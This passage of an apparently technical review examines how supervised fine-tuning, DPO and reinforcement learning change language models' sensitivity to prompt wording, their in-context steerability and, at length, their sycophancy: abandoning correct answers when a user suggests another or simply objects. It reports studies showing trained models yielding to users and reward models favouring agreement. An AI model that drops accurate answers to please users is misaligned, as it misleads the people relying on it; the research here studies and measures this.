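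The conventional choice, a weight of 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 model-dataset pairs. Models trained this way were often more sensitive than their base models, as Llama-3-8B was with all three datasets. Lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity, but conversation tests favoured higher ones, so a moderate weight was the best compromise. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that full weight on the response may lead a model to memorise patterns in the example answers.

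Fine-tuning for a single task can have the opposite effect. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. For each model, all 10,000 training pairs of query and passage had the same instruction, which either was short or defined relevance in detail. Choi then tested each model with ten other wordings of its instruction and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of its ranking scores.

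| Model | Before training | After training, short instruction | After training, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Training reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. Their average scores also rose, but in the smallest they went from 0.37 to just over 0.5 out of 1, so a ceiling on the scores can't explain why the models became more consistent. In the 8B model, neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two instructions was. A third instruction, also more detailed than the short one, gave almost the same result as the detailed one. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but statistically uncertain difference, and Mistral-7B showed none.

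All of Choi's models had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment measures the effect of further specialisation. A second task, judging products, gave conflicting results for the 8B model. When the model wrote out its answer, sensitivity rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers directly, sensitivity fell from 0.0136 to 0.0119 with one instruction and rose to 0.0138 with the other. The model wrote a valid answer more than 99% of the time in both cases, so formatting errors cannot explain the difference.

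An obvious remedy is to train on many wordings. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested this on four base models, training them on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 from other kinds of task. The table gives the score with the best template, then the worst. In the last column, the model learned from many templates, but each update used only one.

| Model | Base model | One template per dataset | Many templates, one per update |
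|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218, 0.025 | 0.618, 0.308 | 0.648, 0.449 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.640, 0.191 | 0.753, 0.416 | 0.760, 0.462 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.089, 0.030 | 0.629, 0.210 | 0.634, 0.363 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.138, 0.024 | 0.730, 0.519 | 0.723, 0.493 |

Variety in the templates greatly improved the worst scores of the two small models. It helped Qwen3-8B less and slightly harmed Llama3.1-8B. Across all the methods Sadrieh and Štefánik tried, performance still differed by 40% to 57% between the best and worst templates.

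Putting every template for a question into the same update narrowed the spread further, but partly by lowering the best scores. For 57% to 64% of the parameters, at least two templates produced updates of opposite sign, so averaging them cancelled part of the learning signal. In the thesis, Sadrieh combined the updates in a way that resolved these conflicts. This nearly halved the variance between templates for individual questions in models whose weights were all trainable, with little loss of accuracy.

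Two more elaborate methods did not reliably improve on varied templates. PPCL penalises differences between a model's output distributions for two wordings. In both Llama models it produced the smallest differences on new questions from the training tasks, but not on unfamiliar tasks. CoIN trains the model's internal representations to be similar for prompts with the same meaning. This worked where the model had already read the answer, but much less well at the end of the prompt, where a response begins. Training for consistency can work on a narrower target, however. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that fine-tuning for consistent answers to paraphrased questions made one model about as robust as much larger ones.

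### Preference training

Very few studies measure sensitivity to wording immediately before and after preference training. In the study of loss weights, Chatterjee and colleagues applied DPO to all 525 fine-tuned models, using about 60,000 preference pairs, but afterwards reported only benchmark scores, which don't show whether DPO changed POSIX. The average score of conventionally tuned models rose after DPO in 12 of the 15 model-dataset pairs and fell in three. Models tuned with the best weights scored about 8% higher after DPO than conventionally tuned ones.

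Fu and Barez (2025) make a rare comparison on paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Words*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on preferred responses and then applied DPO. The test had 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases, and another language model judged the answers against GPT-4's. The best and worst win rates use the most and least successful wordings of each request, respectively.

| Training | Average win rate | Best wording | Worst wording |
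|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.4% | 47.2% | 1.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 24.6% | 61.0% | 4.8% |

DPO improved the model's results with every kind of wording, and the gap between the best and worst wordings grew from 46 to 56 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, however, that gap shrank from 4.1 to 3.4, so it is unclear from these data whether the model became more sensitive to wording.

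The comparison is also noisy. Fu and Barez developed a method that trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal representation of the prompt. When they applied it to this same Llama model without DPO, the worst win rate was 2.0% in one experiment and 5.0% in another. That difference is nearly as large as the apparent gain from DPO. If a model chooses its words at random, some of its answers to ten paraphrases will also be better than others, even if the prompt's wording has no effect. Lower output entropy would reduce this part of the spread without changing input sensitivity.

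A second study, *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026), separates the stages but examines a different kind of irrelevant feature. It gave models a question and a passage, and tested whether the passage's length, fluency and overlap with the question predicted whether the model would use it. In two of the three datasets, the passage contradicted what the models had learned. After supervised fine-tuning, all four models relied more on passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. In the model followed step by step, accuracy did not improve as this dependence grew.

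DPO returned these sensitivities to about their level before fine-tuning in Llama-3.2-1B, but in Llama-3.1-8B it strengthened the preference for passages that shared words with the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the preference data. Chosen responses had higher word overlap than rejected ones in both datasets, but the gap was 0.031 in the larger model's dataset and 0.008 in the smaller model's. Later training on verifiable rewards mostly preserved the direction of DPO's changes.

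The explanation agrees with the theory of tilted distributions, in which the optimum becomes more sensitive to a surface feature if the reward gap varies with that feature. But the two models also differ in size and supervised training, and the pattern was less consistent for claim verification. Training the same model separately on two preference datasets that differ only in word overlap would be a stronger test.

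### Verifiable rewards and new question formats

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, used GRPO to train two vision-language models to answer questions about images, with rewards from an automatic check of the answer. They trained separate versions on exam, medical and legal questions, then tested them with the training template and up to 15 others that preserved the meaning. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over their seven tests.

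| Model | Training | Training template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| | GRPO | 52.2 | 49.2 |
| | GRPO, five templates | 51.5 | 50.4 |
| | Prompt-Invariant RLVR | 52.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| | GRPO | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| | GRPO, five templates | 57.0 | 56.1 |
| | Prompt-Invariant RLVR | 58.4 | 57.8 |

With new templates, the GRPO version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost its whole advantage over the original model. Its accuracy on PathVQA, a test about medical images, fell from 48.1% to 41.4%, below the original model's 42.4%. On the mathematical test MathVista it fell from 70.1% to 65.7%, while the original model rose to 69.6%. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B lost much less and kept a small average lead. The benefit of training also survived on some tasks. On VQA-RAD, which asks about radiology images, the older model's GRPO version still led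 by 4.9 points.

Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning can similarly lose their advantage when instructions are paraphrased. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) compares agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 95.8% of tasks, compared with 82.1% for Qwen3-14B without that training. With paraphrased instructions, the rates were 61.8% and 60.1%. Because the two agents use different models, this is weaker evidence about the effect of training than a comparison within one model. Paraphrasing reduced every agent's success rate by at least a fifth, including those without reinforcement learning.

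### Overfitting to the prompt format

The tilt does not explain these losses. The tilted distribution defines an optimum for every prompt, including those that never occur in training, but the model receives rewards only on its training prompts. Its behaviour on other prompts depends on how far the changes to the network carry over to them.

Suppose a right and a wrong answer are equally likely under two wordings of a question. The right answer gets a reward of 1, the wrong one gets 0, and β = 0.25. At the optimum, the log-odds of the right answer rise by 4 under both wordings, and its probability is 98%. If only the first wording occurs in training and a quarter of the change carries over to the second, the probabilities are 98% and 73%. The log-odds then differ by 3 between the wordings, although the reward does not depend on wording.

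A learned reward model could produce the same symptom through the tilt, by scoring answers differently when the question is reworded. Training on more wordings should reduce overfitting, but it would not correct an inconsistent reward model. The GRPO results point to overfitting, because there the reward was an automatic check against a known answer, which does not depend on the question's wording.

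Models did worse on PathVQA and MathVista after training than before, which incomplete carry-over alone can't explain. Tang and colleagues offer a further reason, which concerns answer format. Their prompts tell the model how to mark its final answer so that the checker can find it. If every training prompt specifies the same mark, a model that always uses that mark gets the same reward as one that follows the instruction. When a test specifies a different mark, the model that always uses the training mark fails even if its reasoning is correct.

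This failure is a lack of input sensitivity. A new instruction about how to mark the answer is a relevant change, and a model that has overfitted to one format ignores it. A fall in accuracy on new templates could therefore mean that the model responds too much to irrelevant wording or too little to the format instruction. Scoring the content of the answers separately from their format would help distinguish the two explanations.

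The usual reward makes the problem harder to correct. It is 1 only if both the format and the answer are right, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets zero, just as a wrong answer does. If half of outputs have the right format and, independently, half have the right answer, format alone accounts for a third of the variance in reward.

### Prompt-Invariant RLVR

Tang and colleagues' remedy, Prompt-Invariant RLVR, changes both the reward and the prompts. The main reward is +1 for a right answer in the requested format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format and −1 if the checker finds no answer. A small extra score depends on the response's meaning, regardless of format. Training uses five prompt templates. It also shifts the model's internal representation of the instruction in the direction that most reduces the reward, within a fixed limit. A penalty discourages the model from predicting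 different tokens for the shifted and original instructions.

The method had the highest average accuracy in both columns of the table, and new templates reduced that accuracy by less than one point on either model. But on GMAI, a medical test with unfamiliar material, both models still lost 2.7 points, more than they lost with GRPO on five templates.

It is unclear which parts of the method matter. On the exam questions, new templates changed average accuracy by −2.3 points for plain GRPO and +0.6 for the full method. The change was 0.0 without the shifted instructions and −0.9 without the five templates. Tang and colleagues treat differences of up to 1.5 points as inconclusive, so the experiment does not show that the shifted instructions or the new reward add anything to varied templates.

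Stronger alterations to the questions caused larger losses. On VQA-RAD, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 12.1 points when trained with plain GRPO and 7.3 when trained with Prompt-Invariant RLVR, while the original model gained 1.4. Some of these alterations do more than reword a question. On MathVista, they turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, and every model lost 47 to 49 points, including those trained without reinforcement learning.

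## Language models: a user's opinion added to the question

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly will often change its answer if the user adds "I think the answer is B". This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when that makes the answer less accurate. Adding the opinion is an unusually exact test of input sensitivity, because it changes the input by only one sentence and researchers can read the probability of every possible answer directly from the model.

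The added sentence can be relevant, since an opinion is evidence if the person tends to be right. Suppose a professor names the right one of four options 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. The professor is then 27 times as likely to say "B" when B is right as when C is right, so the statement should raise the log-odds of B over C by log 27, or about 3.3. An option picked at random should have no effect. If someone who is wrong 95% of the time names an option, its log-odds should fall by about 1.8.

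### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had the OLMo-2 base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at release. They had the same three later stages for Tülu-3, which starts from the Llama-3.1 base model, but only the base model and the released version for each of Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

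The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and a set from earlier research on sycophancy. Each question appeared once on its own and 80 times with an added sentence. There were 40 added sentences, each with one version that named the right option and another that named a wrong one. Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the option letters just before the model answered. When they let the models continue writing, the written letter almost always matched the most probable one, although two base models sometimes wrote no letter.

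Suppose a model correctly answers C without a suggestion, and the user then suggests B. The gap is the log-odds of C over B, and its value without the suggestion measures the model's confidence in C relative to B. The push, as before, is how much the suggestion reduces the gap. A flip occurs if B becomes the most probable answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. In the invented example below, the push is 3.5 for both a base model and a tuned model on five questions that both answer correctly without the suggestion.

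| Question | Base model's gap, without and with the suggestion | Tuned model's gap, without and with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −2.5 | 3, −0.5 |
| 2 | 2, −1.5 | 6, 2.5 |
| 3 | 3, −0.5 | 9, 5.5 |
| 4 | 4, 0.5 | 12, 8.5 |
| 5 | 5, 1.5 | 15, 11.5 |

The base model flips on three questions and the tuned model on one. Even if the push on the tuned model rose to 5, that model would still flip on only one. To compare models at similar gaps, Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model knew into fifths. In the example, both models flip when the starting gap is 3.

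Lowering the sampling temperature multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor. This enlarges the gap and the push by the same factor, so it doesn't change which answers flip. Training reduces flips only if it enlarges the gaps by a larger factor than the pushes.

### Firmer answers that move as far as before

In all the models, training after the base stage increased the median lead of the model's answer over its second choice, by a factor of about 2 to 20 depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy did not improve as much. It changed by at most three percentage points on MMLU, though it rose by up to 17 on TruthfulQA. The released models gave their chosen answers a median probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Their answers to a fixed question had therefore become less varied.

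Within each model, the push from "I think the answer is B" varied by at most a factor of two or three between the loosest and firmest fifths of questions, while the gap grew several-fold, so flips became much rarer. The firmer released models flipped less often than their base models, although the suggestion pushed them at least as much.

As with paraphrases, rewarding correct answers regardless of the user's opinion would have this effect in the tilted distribution. But preference training wasn't the only cause, since the lead grew during supervised fine-tuning as well as during DPO in both OLMo-2 and Tülu-3.

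Making the base model larger did not have the same effect as this training. In base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the leads stayed between 2 and 5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model had a lead of 3.5 in a plain prompt, compared with 5.0 for the released 8-billion-parameter version. The user's sentence moved the log-odds in Llama-3.1 by 2 to 4 at both sizes.

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) independently made the same split between gap and push. They gave 56 models questions with two possible answers and added endorsements of the wrong one. Across 23 pairs of base and released models, training increased the gap by a median of 10.75 and the push by a median of 2.67. On questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without pressure, the flip rate was 23.3% for base models and 16.3% for released models.

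The released models' gaps were also spread over a range 3.9 times as wide as the base models'. When De Marez and colleagues divided each push by the spread of that model's gaps, they could no longer detect a difference in push between base and released models. The larger push may therefore reflect a general stretching of the log-odds rather than a particular sensitivity to users' opinions. The gaps were still larger in the released models after the same adjustment, which explains the fall in flips.

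The benefit of training depended on model size. De Marez and colleagues compared each released model with its base model, using the form of pressure that flipped each one most often. The released model flipped less often in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The benefit also depended on how many questions were close to a tie between answers. When the user offered a bribe for the wrong answer, training made the model's answer to the typical question much harder to flip, but the overall flip rate hardly changed because training prevented 327 flips and caused 301 new ones.

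### How much weight each source gets

Yao and colleagues also varied who made the claim and how strongly they made it. They ranked the sentences by how much each one moved the model and called this ranking a ladder. Base models already showed such a ladder. A statement from a professor moved them more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and "I insist the answer is B" moved them more than "I think the answer might be B".

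Ten such comparisons for each of the five lineages on each of the four datasets tested whether training reordered the ladder. In 196 of the 200 comparisons, the difference had the same direction in the released model as in its base model. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore does not begin with preference optimisation.

Part of the effect comes from merely mentioning an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. Compared with this mention, the unreliable stranger's statement had almost no extra effect on base models, while the professor's and the user's statements each added about 1 to the log-odds. Training raised these additions to between 2 and 4 in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left them roughly unchanged in Llama-3.1 and Tülu-3.

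A larger response to a professor is reasonable by the calculation above, but other responses are harder to defend. No sentence made any model less likely to choose the option that sentence named, even when the speaker was nearly always wrong, and the user's own insistence moved the models more than the professor's. Training introduced a discount for the unreliable stranger, but it was small in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. In released Qwen2.5 models with at least 14 billion parameters, the discount reached about 4 in the chat format.

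### When the user objects

In a second set of tests, the user replied after the model had answered. One reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", gave no reason and named no alternative. Yao and colleagues could measure the response in only three base models, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter. On MMLU, these three models usually kept their answers. They dropped at most 20% of the answers in each fifth, except in the two loosest fifths for Qwen2.5. The released models dropped more than half of their loosest answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

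Every trained checkpoint with a measurable base model yielded to the user's opinion more often than that base model did, however firmly the user stated it. But on the dataset with only two options, base models yielded too, perhaps because doubting one answer leaves only the other.

The sentence "I think the answer is B" changed 12% to 52% of the trained models' correct answers on MMLU when it was part of a single prompt, and 61% to 100% when the user sent it as a reply to the model's answer. Firm answers were often not much less likely to change, as the last column shows.

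| Lineage | Extra push from a professor or the user | Answers dropped after a bare objection | Firmest answers changed after the user names B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | grows | more at each stage after supervised fine-tuning | all, at every trained stage |
| Tülu-3 | about the same | most after supervised fine-tuning, fewer after DPO | a third to three quarters |
| Llama-3.1 | about the same | more than the base model | nearly all |
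| Qwen2.5 | grows | more than the base model | about a quarter |
| Mistral | grows | more than the base model, but few of the firmest | nearly all |

Yao and colleagues call it compliance when a model gives up firmly held answers as readily as weakly held ones, because someone weighing evidence would need more of it to abandon a firmly held answer. They conclude that training after the base stage creates this behaviour. That conclusion is better supported when the user only objects than when the user names an alternative, B, because the Llama-3.1 base model also switched on about half of its answers at every level of firmness when the user named B. On its firmest answers, the released Qwen2.5 model resisted the user more than the base model did.

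The effect of preference optimisation also differed between models. DPO made OLMo-2 give in to a bare objection more often and Tülu-3 less often. Both models already showed this behaviour after supervised fine-tuning, before DPO.

### Why earlier studies disagree

According to Yao and colleagues, many earlier disagreements arose because researchers used "sycophancy" both for agreeing with a claim in the prompt and for giving way in conversation. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions in the prompt, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues reported similar behaviour in large base models in 2023. Both studies tested claims in the prompt, so their results do not conflict with the finding that giving way in conversation appears later. But this distinction cannot explain every conflict, because OpenAI's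 base models showed little or no sycophancy when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez and colleagues' opinion tests on them.

It also doesn't explain the results of Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They added misleading cues to questions and counted how often base and released models from five families flipped their answers. The Llama-3.1 base model flipped 11 times and the released version about 5,950 times. The released versions of Gemma, Mistral and OLMo-2 also flipped more often than their base models, but the reverse was true for Qwen2.5. For OLMo-2, flips rose from 5.3% of correctly answered questions in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

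Yao and colleagues also counted flips in single prompts, but found fewer in released models than in base models. Separating gap from push cannot explain why the two flip counts move in opposite directions. The choice of cues may explain part of the difference, because only one of Gupta and colleagues' seven cues was a user's suggestion. The others included irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers and an invented earlier reply attributed to the model. The released OLMo-2 followed the invented reply 99% of the time. That cue resembles a conversation, and Yao and colleagues also found trained models more susceptible in conversations.

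One apparent conflict may come from different uses of the word "base". Yao and colleagues cite *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that small base models drop about half of their correct answers when challenged (40.7% for Gemma-3 and 51.7% for Llama 3.2). But Genadi and colleagues use "base" for a model whose internal activity they have not altered, and its replies include "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies." These models had probably already learned to act as assistants, so the rates are poor evidence about pretraining.

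### How a reward increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues asked when preference optimisation should make a model agree more with false beliefs. Let A be 1 if an output endorses the user's false view and 0 if it corrects it. For a fixed prompt, their theorem gives the change in the average of A between the reference model and the tilted distribution:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

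The covariance is over outputs from the reference model. The theorem holds because the average of A in the tilted distribution is the reference model's average of A exp(r/β) divided by Z(x), where Z(x) is the reference model's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the reference model's average of A leaves the covariance of A and exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Agreement therefore increases when agreeing outputs tend to have larger values of exp(r/β).

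Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where p is the reference model's probability of agreeing, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing outputs and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. Suppose m₁ = 2 and m₀ = 1. A reference model that agrees 30% of the time will agree 46% of the time after training. One that agrees 1% of the time will agree only 2% of the time, because training has few agreeing outputs to reweight. If the model never agrees, A does not vary, so the covariance is zero. With a very small β, however, m₁ might be 1,000 times m₀, and agreement would then rise from 1% to 91%.

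Under weak optimisation, the group of outputs with the higher average reward becomes more common, but under strong optimisation a few very high rewards in the other group can reverse this. Suppose every agreeing output has a reward of 1, while 10% of corrections have a reward of 3 and the rest have 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, and it becomes more common under weak optimisation (β = 2). Under strong optimisation (β = 0.5) it becomes less common, because the corrections with a reward of 3 become much more likely.

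The theorem concerns how often a model agrees, but a simple reward connects it to gap and push. The right answer gets a reward of a, and whichever answer the user suggests gets a reward of b. In the tilted distribution, the gap without a suggestion grows by a/β and the push grows by b/β. A reference model with a gap of 2 and a push of 3 flips. With β = 1, a = 4 and b = 1, the gap becomes 6 and the push becomes 4, so the model no longer flips even though the suggestion moves it further than before. Swapping the two rewards makes the gap 3 and the push 7, so the model flips by a wide margin. As β approaches 0, whether the model flips depends only on which reward is larger.

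### How often rewards favour agreement

A learned reward's preference for agreement comes from comparisons between an output that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the usual model of preferences fits, the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing output determine whether agreeing or correcting outputs have the higher average reward. A simple majority for agreement isn't enough. Suppose people choose the agreeing output 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so corrections have the higher average reward.

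Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's earlier answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 outputs that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing outputs had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

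On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward favoured correction. Shapira and colleagues tested both groups of prompts by sampling several outputs from a fine-tuned model and keeping the one with the highest reward. With more samples, the selected outputs agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. A version trained with PPO also agreed more often overall than the model it started from.

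The selection test supports the predicted direction well, but the share of 30% to 40% is less certain. Shapira and colleagues obtained the two sets of outputs by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the sets may also differ in tone or length, which could affect their rewards. Comparing a single pair of models before and after PPO also does not establish how large the effect usually is.

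The theory suggests correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for outputs that agree with the user. If the penalty equals β log(m₁/m₀) whenever that is positive, agreement stays at the reference model's level, and the trained model is otherwise as close as possible in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way. The penalty would also leave in place any deference the reference model already had, which the base models' ladders suggest could be considerable.

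### Preference pairs that don't favour agreement

A model can become more sycophantic even when its preference data do not reward agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) raised 11 objections to the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. The supervised fine-tuned version changed 12% of its answers in response to the objections, and the version further trained with DPO changed 32%. Later training on verifiable rewards left the rate about the same.

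They then looked in the preference data for the cause that Shapira and colleagues propose. A language model judged how strongly each output agreed with the user, and found agreement in 5.9% of chosen outputs and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one output in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen output 10.6% of the time. Only 11 examples in the dataset contained a factual correction by the user, and the chosen output did not abandon a correct answer in any of them.

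Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that had written the outputs. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen output and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model was better, but it also gave way to objections 22.5 times as often. If one model C writes every chosen output and another model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the pairs is log[p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x)]. The tilted distribution is then

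p_β(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) [p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x)]^(1/β)

Measured in log-odds, an objection's effect on the trained model should therefore equal its effect on the reference model plus 1/β times the difference between its effects on C and on R. DPO can copy a difference in input sensitivity even if nobody chose an output because of it.

The experiments support this account. Blank and colleagues trained a model using only the pairs from the two Qwen models, and it changed 35% of its answers, up from 12% before DPO. When they swapped the chosen and rejected outputs, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 more models trained with other pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training a model only to imitate the chosen outputs produced less than half of DPO's increase.

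The formula does not explain why the difference also appears in responses to objections, which the training prompts hardly ever contain. The network must learn it from differences between the two models' ordinary answers. Each pair also seems to contribute only a little of the information. Removing the 60,000 pairs that one detection method ranked as most responsible for the behaviour did not reduce it, while about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect.

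The result also helps explain why DPO affected Tülu-3 differently. Tülu-3's developers trained it on pairs of outputs from a varied pool of models, with another model judging which output was better. The official version gave way to the user's opinion slightly less often after DPO. Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts and starting model but replaced the outputs with ones from the same two Qwen models. After DPO on the new pairs, Tülu-3 gave way more than twice as often as before.

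## Language models: learning a distribution from examples in the prompt

Suppose a prompt lists 20 films with one person's rating of each, then names another film. To predict the next rating, a language model must infer the person's taste from the list. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability in-context steerability. The model must use information in the prompt to replace its usual expectations with a new distribution over outputs. Replacing one person's ratings with another's is a relevant change, so a model that makes the same predictions for both people lacks input sensitivity where users need it.

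Examples can also bring out a skill the model already has, which Sorensen and colleagues call capability elicitation. Three English sentences with French translations prompt a base model to translate a fourth, but the model learned French during pretraining, so three other sentences would have worked just as well. A model can therefore use examples to identify a task and still fail to learn a person's taste from a list of ratings.

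### The Spectrum Suite

Sorensen and colleagues assembled the Spectrum Suite to measure steerability. It contains more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many tasks consist of one person's survey answers, film ratings or judgements of offensive posts. Others contain draws from a random process, such as a biased coin, or interchangeable texts, such as haiku. Each prompt describes the task and then gives a series of example outputs. If the task has inputs, such as questions, each output appears with its input.

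They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main measure was the loss, −log p(y), where y is the actual next output and p(y) is the probability the model assigned to it given the earlier examples. For multiple-choice tasks, they also measured how often the model's most probable answer was correct. They averaged both measures over different numbers of examples. As a control, they ran the same procedure on eight ordinary capability benchmarks, including MMLU exam questions and sentiment classification of film reviews.

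| Measure | Comparisons | Instruction-tuned version worse | No significant difference | Instruction-tuned version better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Loss, multiple choice, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, multiple choice, Llama | 25 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Accuracy, Spectrum Suite | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Accuracy, capability benchmarks | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

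The published counts in the last two rows add up to one less than the stated totals. Two of the seven accuracy gains on the Spectrum Suite were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what instruction-tuned models are trained to do.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no general harm from tuning when the relevant knowledge is already in the model. It tested what models know about real-world distributions, and the instruction-tuned models did at least as well overall as their base models.

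### Overconfidence and insensitivity

Overconfidence can raise a model's loss even when the model uses the examples, so a higher loss does not prove that it ignores them. Suppose a person chooses A over B 70% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39. Their accuracy is identical because both prefer A.

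Much of the measured increase seems to be of this kind. When Gemma predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, its loss was 1.50 in the base version and 4.10 in the instruction-tuned version. These losses correspond to a typical probability of 22% and less than 2%, respectively, for the person's real answer. But accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.1% to 40.4%.

Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.015 to 0.223 on the same task. It was higher after instruction tuning in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, but lower in four of the five for Llama.

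Accuracy is better evidence about steerability because uniform overconfidence does not affect it. It fell in 35 comparisons and rose in seven, so overconfidence can't explain the whole result. But an average over different numbers of examples reflects both how good the model's first guess is and how well it learns from the examples. A more direct test would give one model two people's ratings in turn and measure how much its predictions change.

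### A prior that outweighs the evidence

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the loss of steerability: instruction tuning may create very strong prior expectations, train too heavily on tasks with a single right answer, or overfit to particular benchmarks. They did not test these explanations separately.

A small Bayesian example shows how the first would work. Two models predict whether a person will rate a film "good" or "bad", and both start by expecting 80% "good". The first model's prior counts as much as 5 earlier ratings, 4 of them good. The second model's prior counts as much as 50, with 40 good. The prompt then shows 2 good ratings and 8 bad ones. The predicted probabilities of "good" are

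weak prior: (4 + 2)/(5 + 10) = 0.40

strong prior: (40 + 2)/(50 + 10) = 0.70

The first model now predicts a bad rating, while the second still predicts a good one. If the person keeps rating one film in five as good, the first model reaches even odds after 5 ratings and the second after 50. Before any examples, the two models have the same output entropy, so measuring variety at that point would not reveal this difference between them.

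A reward that doesn't depend on the prompt could also produce a similar failure. The last row of the table uses the weak prior and adds 3 to the log-odds of "good", regardless of the examples.

| Model | "Good" before the examples | "Good" after the examples | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prior | 80% | 40% | 1.8 |
| Strong prior | 80% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Weak prior with a bonus for "good" | 99% | 93% | 1.8 |

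With the bonus, the examples move the log-odds as far as before, but the model initially favours "good" too strongly for them to change its prediction. Released models responded to users' stated opinions in much this way. Accuracy on the Spectrum Suite cannot distinguish the strong prior from the bonus, since the model keeps predicting "good" in both cases, but the change in log-odds would.

### Training on whole distributions

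As a remedy, Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning, which trains a base model on about 38,800 sequences from part of the suite. Each sequence contains a shuffled series of examples, usually with a task description. The model learns to predict every output, but not the descriptions or inputs. In a fifth of cases the description is missing, so the model has to infer the task from the examples.

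The model has no examples when it predicts the first output after a description. If 60% of people answer "yes" to a question, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, so the model minimises its loss by matching the whole distribution. For later outputs, the loss is lowest when the model updates its prediction by the right amount after each example.

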